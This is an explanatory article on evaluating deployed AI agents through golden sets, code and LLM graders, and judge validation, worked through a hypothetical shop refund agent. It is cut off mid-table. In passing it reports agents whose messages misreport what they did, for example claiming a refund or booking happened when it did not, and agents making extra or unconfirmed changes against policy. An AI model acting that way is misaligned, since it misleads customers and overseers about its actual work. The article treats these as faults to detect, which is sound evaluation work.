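# Automated evaluation coverage for AI systems in production

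## What is an automated quality evaluation of a deployed AI system?

An automated quality evaluation is a repeatable test of whether an AI system does its job well enough. The test gives the system an input, records what happens, and applies a rule or a judgment to the record. Developers call this test an "eval". A deployed system is one that an organisation uses in a product or internally, such as an assistant on a shop's website or a program that sorts incoming invoices. A use case is one such job, with its own users and standard of success.

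Organisations run evals to decide whether a system is fit for release and whether the latest change made it worse. Some also report coverage, the share of a stated total that their evals test, and some say their evals cover every way they use AI. To interpret such a claim, a reader first needs to know what a single eval can establish.

### One test case, from start to finish

A hypothetical online shop for household goods uses a support agent to handle refunds in 50,000 conversations a month. An agent is a system in which a language model (software that generates text in response to text) selects the next step and can call tools, such as code that looks up an order or refunds a card.

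Staff at the shop write a test case, which consists of one input, any context the input needs, and the criteria for passing. In this case, the input is a message from a customer named Dana, who says her kettle arrived cracked and she wants her money back. The context is her order for a $42 kettle and a $35 toaster, which arrived nine days ago, and a policy that allows refunds on damaged goods for thirty days. The right outcome is a single refund of $42. The shop would keep this case with others in a golden set, a curated and versioned collection with answers approved by people who know the job.

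Dana's message leaves out the order number, so the agent has to ask for it. No one can script Dana's reply in advance without knowing how the agent will ask, so a second language model plays Dana. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents this way. The simulated customer has private instructions about who they are and what they want, and replies to whatever the agent writes. The tools in the test act on a copy of the shop's database, which the test program resets before every attempt so that a refund left over from one attempt can't decide the result of the next.

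The test exercises the whole system. For the refund agent, that means the model, which the shop rents from a supplier; the prompt, which contains the model's standing instructions; the retrieval step, which finds the relevant passage of the refund policy; the tools; and the application code, which logs the customer in, passes tool calls to the payment system and displays the reply. A fault in any of these can prevent Dana from getting her refund. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), a set of customer-service tests from Salesforce, also tests the complete agent, because the same model can behave differently with different tools or if requests are routed differently.

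While the conversation runs, the test program saves a trace: every message, tool call and retrieved document, including the final response. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) argue in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that many failures are visible only in the trace. For example, an agent that fetched last year's refund policy could still pay Dana correctly if the rules for kettles hadn't changed. The outcome would not reveal the fault, and the next customer might ask about a product whose rules had changed.

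The next part is the grader, which decides pass or fail. It can be code, a person, or a language model (called an "LLM judge"). Dana's case needs more than one grader.

| Check | Evidence | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| One refund of $42, for the kettle, to the original card | Database after the conversation | Code |
| No change to the toaster or to any other customer's records | Database after the conversation | Code |
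| Identity check before the refund | Order of tool calls in the trace | Code |
| Clear explanation of the refund, with the right amount | Messages to the customer | LLM judge |

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, includes a similar mixture in a refund example that combines a check on the records, a list of required tool calls and written criteria for an LLM judge.

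Under a strict scheme the case passes only if every check passes. Banerjee and colleagues write this as a product,

$$Y = \prod_{c \in D} c(\tau, x_T),$$

where *D* is the set of checks that the case declares, *τ* is the trace, *x<sub>T</sub>* is the final state of the records, and each check *c* comes out as 1 or 0. A single zero makes the whole product zero, so a charming reply cannot make up for a missing refund. Anthropic recommends partial credit for cases with several parts, on the ground that an agent which identified the problem and verified the customer but failed to process the refund is better than one that failed at once. That is true for the engineer who has to repair the agent. It is less true for Dana, who is out $42 either way. Banerjee and colleagues keep the result of each check alongside the strict verdict, which gives the engineer the detail without softening the grade.

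### What the agent wrote and what it did

Half the checks in Dana's case use the database and ignore the conversation, because an agent's messages can misreport what it did. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent whose last message may say the booking went through, while the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Similarly, an LLM judge that sees only the messages would pass one telling Dana that $42 is on its way, whether or not the refund tool ever ran.

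The simplest fault of this kind is a refund that never happened. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) describe others in *One Success Isn't Reliability*: the agent uses the right tool on the wrong record, makes an update before the customer has given a required confirmation, or makes an extra change that breaks policy. Banerjee and colleagues show a test run in which the agent processed a $15.50 checkout twice. Three checks passed because the reply was acceptable and the required actions had all happened in the required order. Only the check on the final records caught the duplicate, because the customer's loyalty balance was 310 instead of 155.

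Grading the final state also lets the agent choose how to do the task. It can read the policy before or after looking up the order, and ask Dana one question or three, and the database should end up the same. Anthropic warns against tests that require a fixed sequence of tool calls, since agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers had not thought of. The identity check in Dana's case can reasonably require verification before the refund, because that sequence is itself the rule. A refund to an unverified stranger is a mistake even if the stranger turns out to be Dana.

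Checking only the final state of the database can also mislead. If the kettle had arrived ninety days ago, the agent should refuse Dana's request and leave the database unchanged, but the database would also be unchanged if the agent crashed on the first message. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) identifies this flaw in τ-bench. One airline task required the agent to deny a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and an agent that did nothing would have passed. Yao and colleagues had already noted that passing under their rules might be necessary but not sufficient for success, since an agent could issue a return that the customer never confirmed. For the ninety-day kettle, the shop therefore needs to check that the agent told Dana no and explained why.

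### Evals and their neighbours

People use the word "eval" more loosely than the refund example suggests. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* lists three meanings: industry benchmarks that compare models in isolation, standard numerical scores for text, and tests a developer writes for its own application. The last are product evals. hamel.dev's guide *AI Evals* illustrates the difference between product evals and benchmarks with an agent that cancels orders. Its product evals might check that the agent picked the correct order and waited for the cancellation to succeed before announcing it. A high score on a graduate-level science benchmark gives little information about either, because the benchmark has no access to the company's systems. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) makes the same distinction, using "frontier evals" for tests of models and "contextual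 evals" for tests of one product or workflow.

τ-bench and CRM-Agent-Bench fall somewhere between the two. They are public benchmarks with made-up businesses inside them, yet they grade whole transactions in the way a product eval should. The shop can borrow their machinery. Their scores tell it about somebody else's refund policy.

Quality evals also differ from operational metrics such as speed, cost and uptime. An agent that answers within a second and never goes down may still issue a refund it should not. NIST's *New Report*, the US standards agency's summary of its work on monitoring deployed AI, separates functionality monitoring (whether the system continues to work as intended) from operational monitoring (whether it maintains consistent service). These categories do not match the distinction exactly, because NIST puts high-quality output in a separate category, human factors. Banerjee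 and colleagues report delay and cost next to the pass rate but keep both out of the pass criterion. One test run can produce all of these numbers, which makes them easy to confuse on a dashboard.

A guardrail sits between the agent and the customer and can stop a reply or an action before it goes through. The shop might block every refund above $100, for example, or strip card numbers out of messages. An evaluator, in hamel.dev's usage, typically runs after the response and measures it. Its verdict goes into a dashboard or a test report and doesn't change the answer the customer received. The two differ largely in how much time they have. A guardrail usually has a few milliseconds, so it relies on simple rules for clear-cut failures, and each false alarm blocks a legitimate customer. An evaluator has time to use a slow LLM judge. The same check can serve as both guardrail and evaluator if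 it is fast enough and rarely wrong. Because a guardrail is part of the system, a test case can also test the guardrail itself. In one such case, a customer demands a $400 refund, and the case passes if the guardrail blocks it.

Some product evals test new abilities (capability evals), and others check that a change hasn't broken old ones (regression evals). If the shop wants its agent to handle exchanges, staff can write exchange cases that the agent mostly fails today and improve the agent until it passes them. Dana's case becomes a regression eval once the agent handles it reliably. Anthropic expects capability evals to start with a low pass rate and regression evals to have a nearly perfect one, and lets cases "graduate" from the first group to the second. A 50% pass rate can therefore be a reasonable starting point on a capability eval but a reason to stop a release on a regression eval.

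Anthropic uses the term "quality eval" only for tests of what an agent can do well. The broader meaning is more useful for a deployed system, because a refund agent that has stopped paying refunds has a quality problem, whatever the test suite that detects it is called.

### Why ordinary software tests do not suffice

A conventional software test feeds in a fixed input and compares the output with the one right answer. This method works well for parts of the refund agent. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides an application into a shell of ordinary code, a layer that assembles the prompts, and the model at the core. The function that turns "$42.00" into the format the payment system expects belongs to the shell, so a conventional test is enough for it. Conventional tests become less useful for parts of the application closer to the model.

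Outputs vary between runs, which is one difficulty in testing these systems. On a second run of Dana's case, the agent may phrase its question differently, call its tools in another order or, occasionally, refund the toaster. A test can therefore pass and then fail with no change to the system. Huo and colleagues point out that the developer may be unable to tell whether a failure comes from a real defect or from sampling, the partly random way a model picks its words. Repeating the test helps, and Anthropic runs several attempts at each test case, which it calls trials, because a single pass may be luck.

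Even a perfectly consistent agent would have many acceptable ways to answer Dana. A cheerful line and a formal paragraph can both be right, but a test that compares replies with one stored answer would fail nearly all acceptable replies. Chrome for Developers' *Introducing AI Evals* gives the example of a program that invents company mottos, where no single correct answer exists. A refund reply is easier to test than a motto because the amount has one right value, even though the wording can vary. The test's author can check the amount with code and have a judge assess the wording.

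The agent's behaviour can also change when the shop hasn't changed its own code. Suppliers sometimes update a hosted model without changing the address customers use to reach it, and *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes developers who have to work out the effects afterwards. It also reviews earlier research showing that a new version can be better overall but worse at particular tasks, which for the shop might include refunds. OpenAI's *API Overview* tells customers to expect changes in behaviour between versions of a model, and advises them to pin one version and run evals on their applications. Pinning only postpones the problem, because suppliers eventually shut old versions down, and the shop then has to run every case, including Dana's, against the replacement.

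### Before release and on live traffic

The shop evaluates the refund agent both before and after a release. Before a release, it runs development-time evals, which many engineers call offline evals, on cases like Dana's, where a mistake affects no real customer. After the release, it uses production monitoring, which measures the live system on real traffic and is usually called online evaluation when graders score the outputs. hamel.dev recommends running a small curated set of cases before changes go live and grading a sample of live traces afterward. OpenAI likewise tells business leaders to keep measuring real outputs from real inputs after launch. Graders usually have a known correct answer only for the development-time cases. For the test case, staff have already determined that $42 is the right amount. For a real conversation, one of 50,000 that month, the database can show that the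 agent refunded $42, but usually nobody has recorded whether it should have done so.

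## What is a golden set, and how is one built and kept current?

A golden set is a curated, versioned collection of test cases. It is curated in that someone picked each case for a reason, and versioned so that staff can later recover the exact cases and answers behind any score. For each case, someone who knows the task has approved the correct answer or the pass criteria. The shop can grade Dana's case from its golden set only because someone there decided beforehand that $42 was the right refund.

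The approved part of a golden set example can be less than a complete answer. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, defines a golden set as inputs with "known-good outputs or annotated properties". For a refund reply, it is often enough to specify the right amount and accept any wording. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) also accepts a list of required facts instead of a reference answer, if the facts come from domain experts or authoritative documents.

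A public benchmark such as τ-bench has approved answers too, but they follow the rules of an invented business. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (Rudd, Andrews and Tully, 2025) adds that a model may have seen a public benchmark's questions in training, which inflates its score. The guide calls a set "silver" when a model generated it. A model could write two hundred refund requests with expected answers in an afternoon, and each would become a golden case once the refunds manager had checked it. A raw sample of the shop's logs contains real requests, but nobody has recorded what the agent should have done.

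Shopify's *Building Production Ready Agentic Systems* describes a move away from "golden" datasets. For Sidekick, its assistant for merchants, the company now samples real conversations and has at least three product experts label them. The labeled sample would still be a golden set under the definition above, but Shopify now picks the cases differently. A random sample keeps the mix of real traffic, so its pass rate estimates how often merchants get a good answer. A hand-picked set deliberately includes more rare and difficult requests. It is better at catching a known fault when it returns, but its pass rate is a poor measure of the average customer's experience.

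### A complete case

Written out in full, Dana's case might look like this.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | refund-damaged-014, version 3 |
| Origin | Real conversation, with personal details changed |
| Failure mode | Agent refunds the whole order when one item is damaged |
| Opening message | "My kettle arrived cracked and I want my money back" |
| Simulated customer | Gives her order number only if asked; wants money, not a replacement |
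| Starting records | One order, delivered 3 March: kettle $42, toaster $35 |
| Test date | 12 March, fixed |
| Policy | Refunds on damaged goods for thirty days (policy version 7) |
| Pass criteria | One $42 refund to the original card; no other record changed; identity check before the refund; clear explanation with the right amount |
| Reference solution | Saved run that meets all four criteria |
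| Tags | Damaged item, partial refund, missing order number |
| Approved by | Refunds manager, 14 March |

The fixed test date is easy to forget. Without it, the kettle would pass the thirty-day limit three weeks later, and the case would then fail an agent for correctly refusing the refund. The tags let staff count how many cases involve, say, a missing order number. Rudd and colleagues recommend such tags, as well as storing any background facts a grader needs, as long as those facts don't come from the system under test.

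### From traces to cases

Building a golden set starts with reading traces, because nobody can choose good cases before knowing how the agent goes wrong. Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar call this stage error analysis in their hamel.dev guide. Someone who knows the job reads the traces and writes a free-form note on whatever looks wrong from the customer's side. They advise concentrating on the first failure in each trace, since an agent that looks up the wrong order will usually get the amount wrong as well. They also advise noting problems that the model didn't cause, such as when the agent tells a customer that an order has shipped but gives no tracking link because no tool could supply one.

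The reader then sorts the notes into failure modes and counts them. "Refunded the toaster too" and "refunded the whole basket" probably belong in the same group. A language model can propose the groups, but a person has to check them. hamel.dev gives the example of a model that files "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" under "login issues", although they need different fixes.

Reading stops when new traces no longer reveal failure modes or change the existing ones, a point that qualitative researchers call theoretical saturation. hamel.dev suggests a varied pool of about 100 traces, and more if the reader is still learning. A person should annotate at least the first 30 before an AI agent suggests any failures, because early suggestions can bias the reader's judgment. OpenAI gives business leaders a similar figure, 50 to 100 outputs from an early version. Saturation is a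 sensible place to stop, but the list of failure modes may still be incomplete. A fault in one conversation per thousand would affect fifty of the shop's customers a month but would probably not appear in a random hundred traces.

Anthropic recommends starting the set with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, and suggests looking in the team's existing manual checks, bug tracker and support queue. Failures that hurt users most come first. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* asks for typical, edge and adversarial cases, so the shop's first thirty might include a dozen ordinary refunds, a few cases for each failure mode, and a customer who claims that a manager has already approved $400.

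Anthropic's reason for starting so small is that early changes to an agent tend to have large effects, which a small set can detect. Commey, for example, tested five prompt variants on two small open models, with thirty cases for each type of task. When Commey appended generic rules to the user prompt, one model's passes on questions about supplied documents fell from 26 of 30 to 9, a drop large enough to see in a small sample. The thirty cases were mechanical expansions of a smaller handwritten set, so they are weaker evidence than thirty separate ones would be. A mature agent also changes in smaller steps, and a drop from 26 to 24 could easily be luck.

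Later sets are larger. Commey suggests 50 to 200 cases, few enough to run on every change. According to hamel.dev, sets often grow past 100, and their final size depends on how many important workflows and known failures they need to represent. These counts are separate from the 100 traces in the error analysis, which are meant to be read, and many of which will never become test cases. An LLM judge also needs its own labelled examples so that staff can check its verdicts against human ones.

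### Criteria, reference solutions and cases where nothing should happen

Anthropic's standard for a good test case is that two domain experts, working independently, would reach the same verdict. "The agent states the amount and the card it will go to" probably meets this standard, while "The agent handles the refund well" doesn't. The grader also shouldn't check for anything the task doesn't specify. Anthropic cites tasks in Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark, that asked an agent to write a script without specifying where to save it, although the tests checked only one location. The shop's policy may also have a gap. If Dana paid $6 for delivery and the policy doesn't mention delivery charges, two experts could disagree about whether $42 is right. Rewording the test won't settle this, so somebody has to decide what the shop owes her.

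Experts disagree even about products they know well. At Shopify, agreement between the human labellers was 0.69 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One way to avoid the problem is to discard disputed cases. *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025) describes an internal golden dataset that kept only real conversations on which both evaluators agreed about all three qualities they rated. This keeps the labels clean but removes the conversations that people find hardest to judge, so a system can score well without being tested on them. hamel.dev recommends using the disagreements to refine the criteria instead. The experts label the same cases separately, find the part of the criteria that divided them, add a rule or an example, and relabel the affected cases. If they still disagree, one designated expert decides and records the reason.

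Each case should also have a reference solution, a known working output that passes every grader. It proves that the task is possible and that the graders accept a correct answer. Faulty tests can make a system's score much too low. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on the public benchmark CORE-Bench. A researcher then found several faults in the test, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after repairs and a switch to a less restrictive agent program, though Anthropic doesn't say how much each contributed. If an agent fails the same case on every attempt, that is therefore a reason to inspect the case before the agent.

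A set also needs cases in which the behaviour under test should not occur. When Anthropic built evals for web search in its Claude app, it included questions that call for a search, such as the weather, and questions the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. Testing only the first kind would have rewarded a model that searched for everything. Similarly, if every customer in the shop's set were owed a refund, an agent that refunded everyone the price of the item they named could pass many cases. The set should include customers who are too late for a refund, customers who want a replacement, and customers who are only asking how refunds work.

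Finally, staff save the set under a version number, next to the prompts it tests. When a score changes, they can tell whether the agent or the set changed.

### Synthetic cases

Before launch, the shop has no traces from its agent to read. After launch, some known failures are too rare to supply enough cases. A language model can write the missing inputs, but a bare request for test questions tends to produce generic and repetitive ones. hamel.dev recommends starting from dimensions, the ways in which requests differ. The shop might choose these:

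- Reason: damaged, wrong item, unwanted, never arrived
- Eligibility: inside the time limit, outside it, excluded product
- Message: complete, no order number, two orders at once, angry

Taking one value from each dimension gives 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 possible combinations. Staff write about twenty by hand to become familiar with the range of requests, and the model adds more. In a separate step, the model turns each combination into a message. "Damaged, outside the limit, no order number" might become "the blender i got at christmas has a crack in it, can i get a refund". Separating the steps makes the phrasing less repetitive. Alternatively, staff can generate every combination and remove the impossible ones, which preserves the rare ones. Letting the model choose combinations produces more realistic requests but tends to miss rare ones. With either method, an expert must approve the correct outcome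 for each case before it joins the golden set.

Generated questions can be very different from real ones. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) compared the two for a chatbot that answers students' questions at a faculty of the Warsaw University of Technology. Google's Gemini Notebook generated 1,851 questions from the faculty's documents, and a survey of students produced 322. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words, compared with 6.8 for the students' questions. One generated question was about the administrative conditions a student must meet to register for the next semester, while students wrote things like "Session end date?". Every generated question had an answer in the documents, because it came from them. No single page could answer 49% of the students' questions, because they were too vague or needed personal or live information. A set made only of generated questions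 would not have tested whether the chatbot can admit that it doesn't know.

Even on the student questions that did have a page, the chatbot's search put that page among its top five results only 53 to 55% of the time, compared with 82 to 90% for the generated questions. The generated questions also made the wrong search method look best. On those questions, a hybrid method that added keyword matching led the alternatives by about five to eight percentage points. On students' questions, it found the right page three fewer times out of 165 than the simpler method on the same database, and took 2.70 seconds per query instead of 1.57. Kucia and Gawlik say that the ranking inverts, but a difference of three questions is weak evidence for that. Even if the two methods are tied on accuracy, the slower one is a poor choice. The result also complicates the finding of *Towards Understanding Bias in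 Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) that synthetic tests may distort comparisons between systems less than they distort absolute scores.

Some of the gap may come from the survey, since people put less effort into a form than into a conversation, and some from running the generator on its default settings. But *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) also reports that synthetic questions were generally more specific and technical than human ones in three of the datasets, though not in a fourth.

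Synthetic questions made the Warsaw chatbot look better than it was, but they can also make a system look worse, so a team can't correct for the error by marking every synthetic score down. *The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) examined how often the question-answering system of the Danish National Encyclopedia needed an expensive extra step, in which a language model rewrites or expands the query before the search. More than 90% of synthetic queries appeared to need it. On 1,000 real queries from the logs, the best search without that step returned sources for 72.2%, leaving 27.8% without any. Real users typed bare topics such as "human anatomy", which keyword matching handles well. The sources returned could still have been the wrong ones, but once the search had found something, the study's LLM judge scored the answers about equally well with and without the extra step.

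Simulated customers such as Dana have similar faults. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. The simulators volunteered names, email addresses and order numbers at the start and tolerated the agent's mistakes, while a real customer might just ask for help with a return "under Sarah". In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that changing the model that plays the customer could change an agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points on τ-bench's retail tasks. Their simulated users also made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. Instructing Dana to give her order number only if asked removes one of the agent's advantages, but it doesn't make her less patient with the agent's mistakes.

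Synthetic cases can show whether the agent handles a given combination, but not how often customers will present it. Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100 real queries before launch. A shop that answered refund emails by hand before it had an agent already has thousands of real queries.

### Criteria drift

The procedure so far assumes that experts can say what a good answer is before they have seen many. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, found that this is often untrue. (The first author is the Shreya Shankar of the hamel.dev guide, so the guide's advice on this point and the study are not independent evidence.)

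The researchers built a tool called EvalGen, which suggests grading criteria, writes checks for them, and keeps the checks that best match a user's thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades. They recruited nine practitioners who had built products with language models and asked them to think aloud while using it for up to forty minutes. The practitioners evaluated outputs from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was asked to identify up to three well-known entities in each of 100 tweets and describe each entity in a sentence.

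Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they graded. They added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants at first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Others became unsure whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet contained only "#Nike". "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one of them said. Another participant twice failed an output that seemed acceptable, just to stay consistent with earlier grades. The researchers called this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out what those criteria are by grading.

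The criteria might have settled with more time, but the researchers doubt it because participants were adapting to the particular outputs in front of them, so a new model or prompt could set off further changes. The study can't settle the question, since it had only nine participants, who spent less than an hour on a task that someone else had chosen. The shop's refunds manager has a written policy and years of practice, so the $42 is unlikely to drift. Criteria about how the agent treats people are more likely to drift. In an example from hamel.dev, a support agent escalates refunds to a human exactly as the policy requires, but a reviewer might need to read several of these conversations before realising how frustrating the process is for the customer.

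Drift in the criteria isn't always an improvement. A reviewer who relaxes "all proper nouns" to "most" may have understood the task better, or may have grown used to what the model produces. The second possibility is worse when a model does the revising. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) warns that when models revise the criteria used to grade their own family, the criteria can come to reflect that family's standard. The shop can keep some control over changing criteria if a person approves each change, writes down the reason, and regrades the earlier cases under the new wording. Otherwise the golden set will contain verdicts made under two standards.

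### Should the evals come before the feature?

Practitioners disagree about whether to write evals before there are any outputs to read. Doing so seems premature if people discover their criteria by reading outputs. Anthropic recommends eval-driven development, in which a team builds evals for a planned ability and then works on the agent until it passes them. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* gives the same advice, and OpenAI's *Eval-Driven System Design* works through an example that starts from a very small labelled set of shop receipts. hamel.dev generally advises against writing evals first.

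Anthropic mainly argues that writing tests reveals when engineers who have read the same specification disagree about what the agent should do in unusual cases. Without those tests, teams can waste weeks on a feature that seems to work but fails an expectation nobody had stated. Anthropic also builds features that depend on what models will be able to do in a few months. Evals written in advance have low pass rates at first, then quickly show which of these features work with a new model.

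hamel.dev's objection is that a language model can fail in endlessly many ways, so a team that writes tests first will test for errors it has imagined and spend effort on measurements that don't affect quality. The expense matters here. An LLM judge takes more than 100 labelled examples and weekly maintenance, by the guide's estimate, and that is a lot to spend on a failure that may never occur. The guide does allow an exception for constraints where success is clear in advance, such as a rule never to mention competitors.

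Both positions rest on experience with products and clients, and they are closer than they sound, since Anthropic also advises drawing a first set from real failures. For the refund agent, each is right about different cases. Before anyone has written a prompt, the shop knows that a refund must match the price paid, that the identity check comes first, and that damaged goods qualify for thirty days. Anthropic is right about these rules, because code can check them easily and writing the cases early may reveal the gap about delivery charges while it is still simple to fix. But the shop can't know in advance that the agent will refund the toaster too, or that customers will find its explanation of the policy insulting. A judge built beforehand for "good tone" would probably look for the wrong thing, so hamel.dev is right about these failures.

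### Keeping the set current

A golden set goes out of date when the business changes. Suppose the shop cuts its limit for damaged goods from thirty days to seven. Dana's kettle arrived nine days before the test date, so the right outcome is now a refusal, and an agent that applied the new policy would fail the old case. *SPRING-5* (2026), a set of tests for agents that depend on written descriptions of their tools, avoids stored answers for this reason. Its build program recalculates every answer from the underlying data and stops if an expected value no longer matches. The shop could calculate refund deadlines from its current policy in the same way. It should not reuse the agent's refund code, because a bug there could make the agent's action and the expected answer wrong in the same way, and the test would still pass.

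Staff have to return to the traces to find out whether customers have begun asking about something new, because recalculation won't reveal it. hamel.dev reports typical review cycles of two to four weeks, with at least 100 fresh traces each time and 10 to 20 a week in between, plus extra reviews after incidents and major changes. Rudd and colleagues suggest that high scores alongside dissatisfied users are another warning sign that the set doesn't represent what users do.

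This work needs an owner. At Anthropic, a dedicated team maintains the shared infrastructure, while product teams and domain experts write most of the cases. The work can take little time when software finds the discrepancies. *DragonCrawl* (2026) describes a system for testing mobile apps that compares a daily sample of its runs with about 10,000 validated sequences of screens and actions. The system's reviewers spend roughly 5% of their time on maintenance and review, because most runs match the approved sequences. A refund set whose criteria depend on judgment would take more effort per case.

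A set can also become too easy, a condition called saturation. When the agent passes every case, the set can still detect a regression but can't show an improvement. Anthropic describes how Qodo, which makes code-review software, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's short coding tests missed the model's gains on longer tasks. Qodo then built harder tests. According to hamel.dev, a 70% pass rate may indicate a more useful eval than a 100% pass rate. That makes sense for capability evals, but not for regression cases that check that basic refunds still work.

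Whether to retire a saturated case depends on how much it costs to run and how much harm the failure would do. hamel.dev recommends keeping a cheap code check running on every change even if it always passes, and running an expensive judge on a saturated set rarely or dropping it. It makes an exception for severe failures, such as a legal assistant disclosing confidential information. An expensive check for that is worth running before every release, preferably after someone has made the check harder. By this reasoning, the database checks in Dana's case should stay permanently, and the LLM judge that reads her explanation could run once a month.

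Every such change affects the score. Suppose the agent passes 95 of 100 cases. Staff retire 40 that it always passes and add 20 difficult new ones, of which it passes 8. It now passes 63 of 80, so its score has fallen from 95% to 79% although the agent hasn't changed. On the 60 cases common to both versions, it still passes 55. *SPRING-5* grew from 320 tasks to 344 and never compares a run on one release with a run on the other. To compare versions, a team can run the old agent on the new set or report results on the shared cases separately. For trends over a year or more, hamel.dev recommends also looking at product measures, such as how many customers leave, because they keep their meaning when the test cases change.

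## When can an automated grader be trusted?

A golden set records what the agent should have done, but a grader has to decide whether the agent did it. Graders make mistakes, and the pass rate includes those mistakes. Before relying on a grader, an organisation needs to know how often the grader passes bad work and fails good work.

### Grading the refund three ways

Suppose the agent refunds $42 for Dana's kettle and tells her, "All sorted! Forty-two dollars will be back on your card in five days." Code, an LLM judge or the refunds manager could grade this conversation.

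| Grader | What it detects well | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Wrong amount, extra refund, missing identity check | Almost nothing per run | Fails a valid answer in an unexpected form |
| LLM judge | Confusing explanation, unhelpful tone | A model call per check, plus expert labels and upkeep | Passes a pleasant conversation that contains a wrong action |
| Person | All of these, and faults nobody has written a check for | Minutes of expert time per conversation | Disagrees with other reviewers, or gets tired |

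Code is the best grader for the database. It can confirm almost instantly that there is one $42 refund and that the toaster's record hasn't changed, and it gives the same answer every time. It is much worse at grading the message. A search for "$42" would fail this reply because the agent spelled out the number, and it would pass "Sorry, we can't refund the $42".

Scores that count the words and phrases a reply shares with a stored answer have the same weakness. In an example from Rudd and colleagues, a summary of the Apollo 11 mission sends the astronauts to Mars but keeps most of the stored answer's phrases. It would score higher on ROUGE, a common overlap measure, than a correct summary that says "moon rocks" instead of "lunar samples".

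An LLM judge can accept the amount written either way. The refunds manager can make every check, and might also notice that card refunds take ten days rather than five, which nobody had thought to test. But at three minutes per conversation, grading a month's 50,000 conversations would take 2,500 hours. Anthropic recommends grading with code wherever possible, using LLM judges where a check needs them, and using people mainly to validate the other graders.

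### What a judge can miss

The judge's error is the most worrying in the table, because a customer who gets an improper refund has no reason to complain. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) measures how often judges make this error. Two OpenAI models acted as airline and retail agents in 2,160 simulated conversations from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The benchmark's code compared the outcome of each conversation with the correct outcome. A judge, GPT-4.1 mini, read the messages and tool calls and returned pass or fail.

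The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it graded the same conversation twice, but it agreed with the code on only 56.2% of conversations. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the code failed. Since either grader could have been wrong, two people labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing any grader's verdict. After weighting the sample to represent all the conversations, the code matched the human labels on whether the agent had handled the request correctly about 82% of the time. The judge matched them 58% of the time, compared with 57% for a grader that passed everything.

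In 11 of the 120 conversations, the agent changed records it should have left alone, for example by cancelling a reservation against policy. The judge passed all 11, with or without the policy document in its prompt. A much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 6 of the 11 without the policy. With the policy, it failed all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that people had found correct in every respect. The policy made it stricter but no better at telling good work from bad.

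A simple rule checks whether the records changed when the task called for a change and stayed the same when it didn't. Like the strictest judge, it caught all 11 of these cases, but it failed only 2 of the 55 correct conversations. However, it can't detect a change with the wrong content. In the shop, it would catch a refund to a customer who was past the time limit but not a $77 refund for Dana's whole order.

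Eleven cases is a small sample, and the two labellers were Im and a colleague at the same organisation. The judges also had to give one verdict on the whole conversation, which is harder than checking for one known fault. Still, the study is good reason for the shop to keep its three code checks and use its judge only for the question that code can't answer.

### Validating a judge against an expert

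hamel.dev recommends building a separate judge for each failure mode and testing it on 100 to 200 examples that a trusted expert has marked pass or fail. For the check on Dana's explanation, the failure mode might be "customer can't tell how much she will get or when". The refunds manager labels 180 replies, and staff divide them into three sets:

1. **Training, 20 replies.** Staff can put these in the judge's prompt as examples of good and bad explanations.
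2. **Development, 80 replies.** Staff run the judge, compare its verdicts with the manager's, and revise the prompt until the two mostly agree.
3. **Test, 80 replies.** Staff run the finished judge on these once, to see how well it does on replies that influenced none of their decisions.

The separate test set matters because each revision of the prompt adapts the judge to the development replies, even if none of them appears in the prompt. After twenty revisions, the judge may grade those 80 replies well and new ones badly. If staff revise the prompt again after a poor test result, they need fresh replies for the next test.

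When a grader disagrees with human labels during development, the cause is often vague instructions or missing context, and sometimes a wrong human label or criteria drift. Anthropic suggests letting the grader answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide, so that it doesn't invent a reason for a verdict.

The test measures the judge's true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of good outputs it passes, and its true negative rate (TNR), which is the share of bad outputs it fails. (hamel.dev uses "positive" to mean that an error is present, which swaps the two names.) If the judge passes 38 of the 40 good replies in a test set and fails 32 of the 40 bad ones, its TPR is 95% and its TNR is 80%.

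Whether catching 80% is enough depends on the harm a miss would cause. Missing one in five unclear explanations may be tolerable, but missing one in five improper disclosures of a customer's address would not be. The estimate is also rough, because with 32 of 40 caught, the true rate could plausibly be from about 65% to 90%.

### Why overall agreement misleads when failures are rare

It is tempting to replace the two rates with one figure, the share of outputs on which the judge and the expert agree. Suppose 1% of 10,000 replies are bad, and a judge catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones:

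| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
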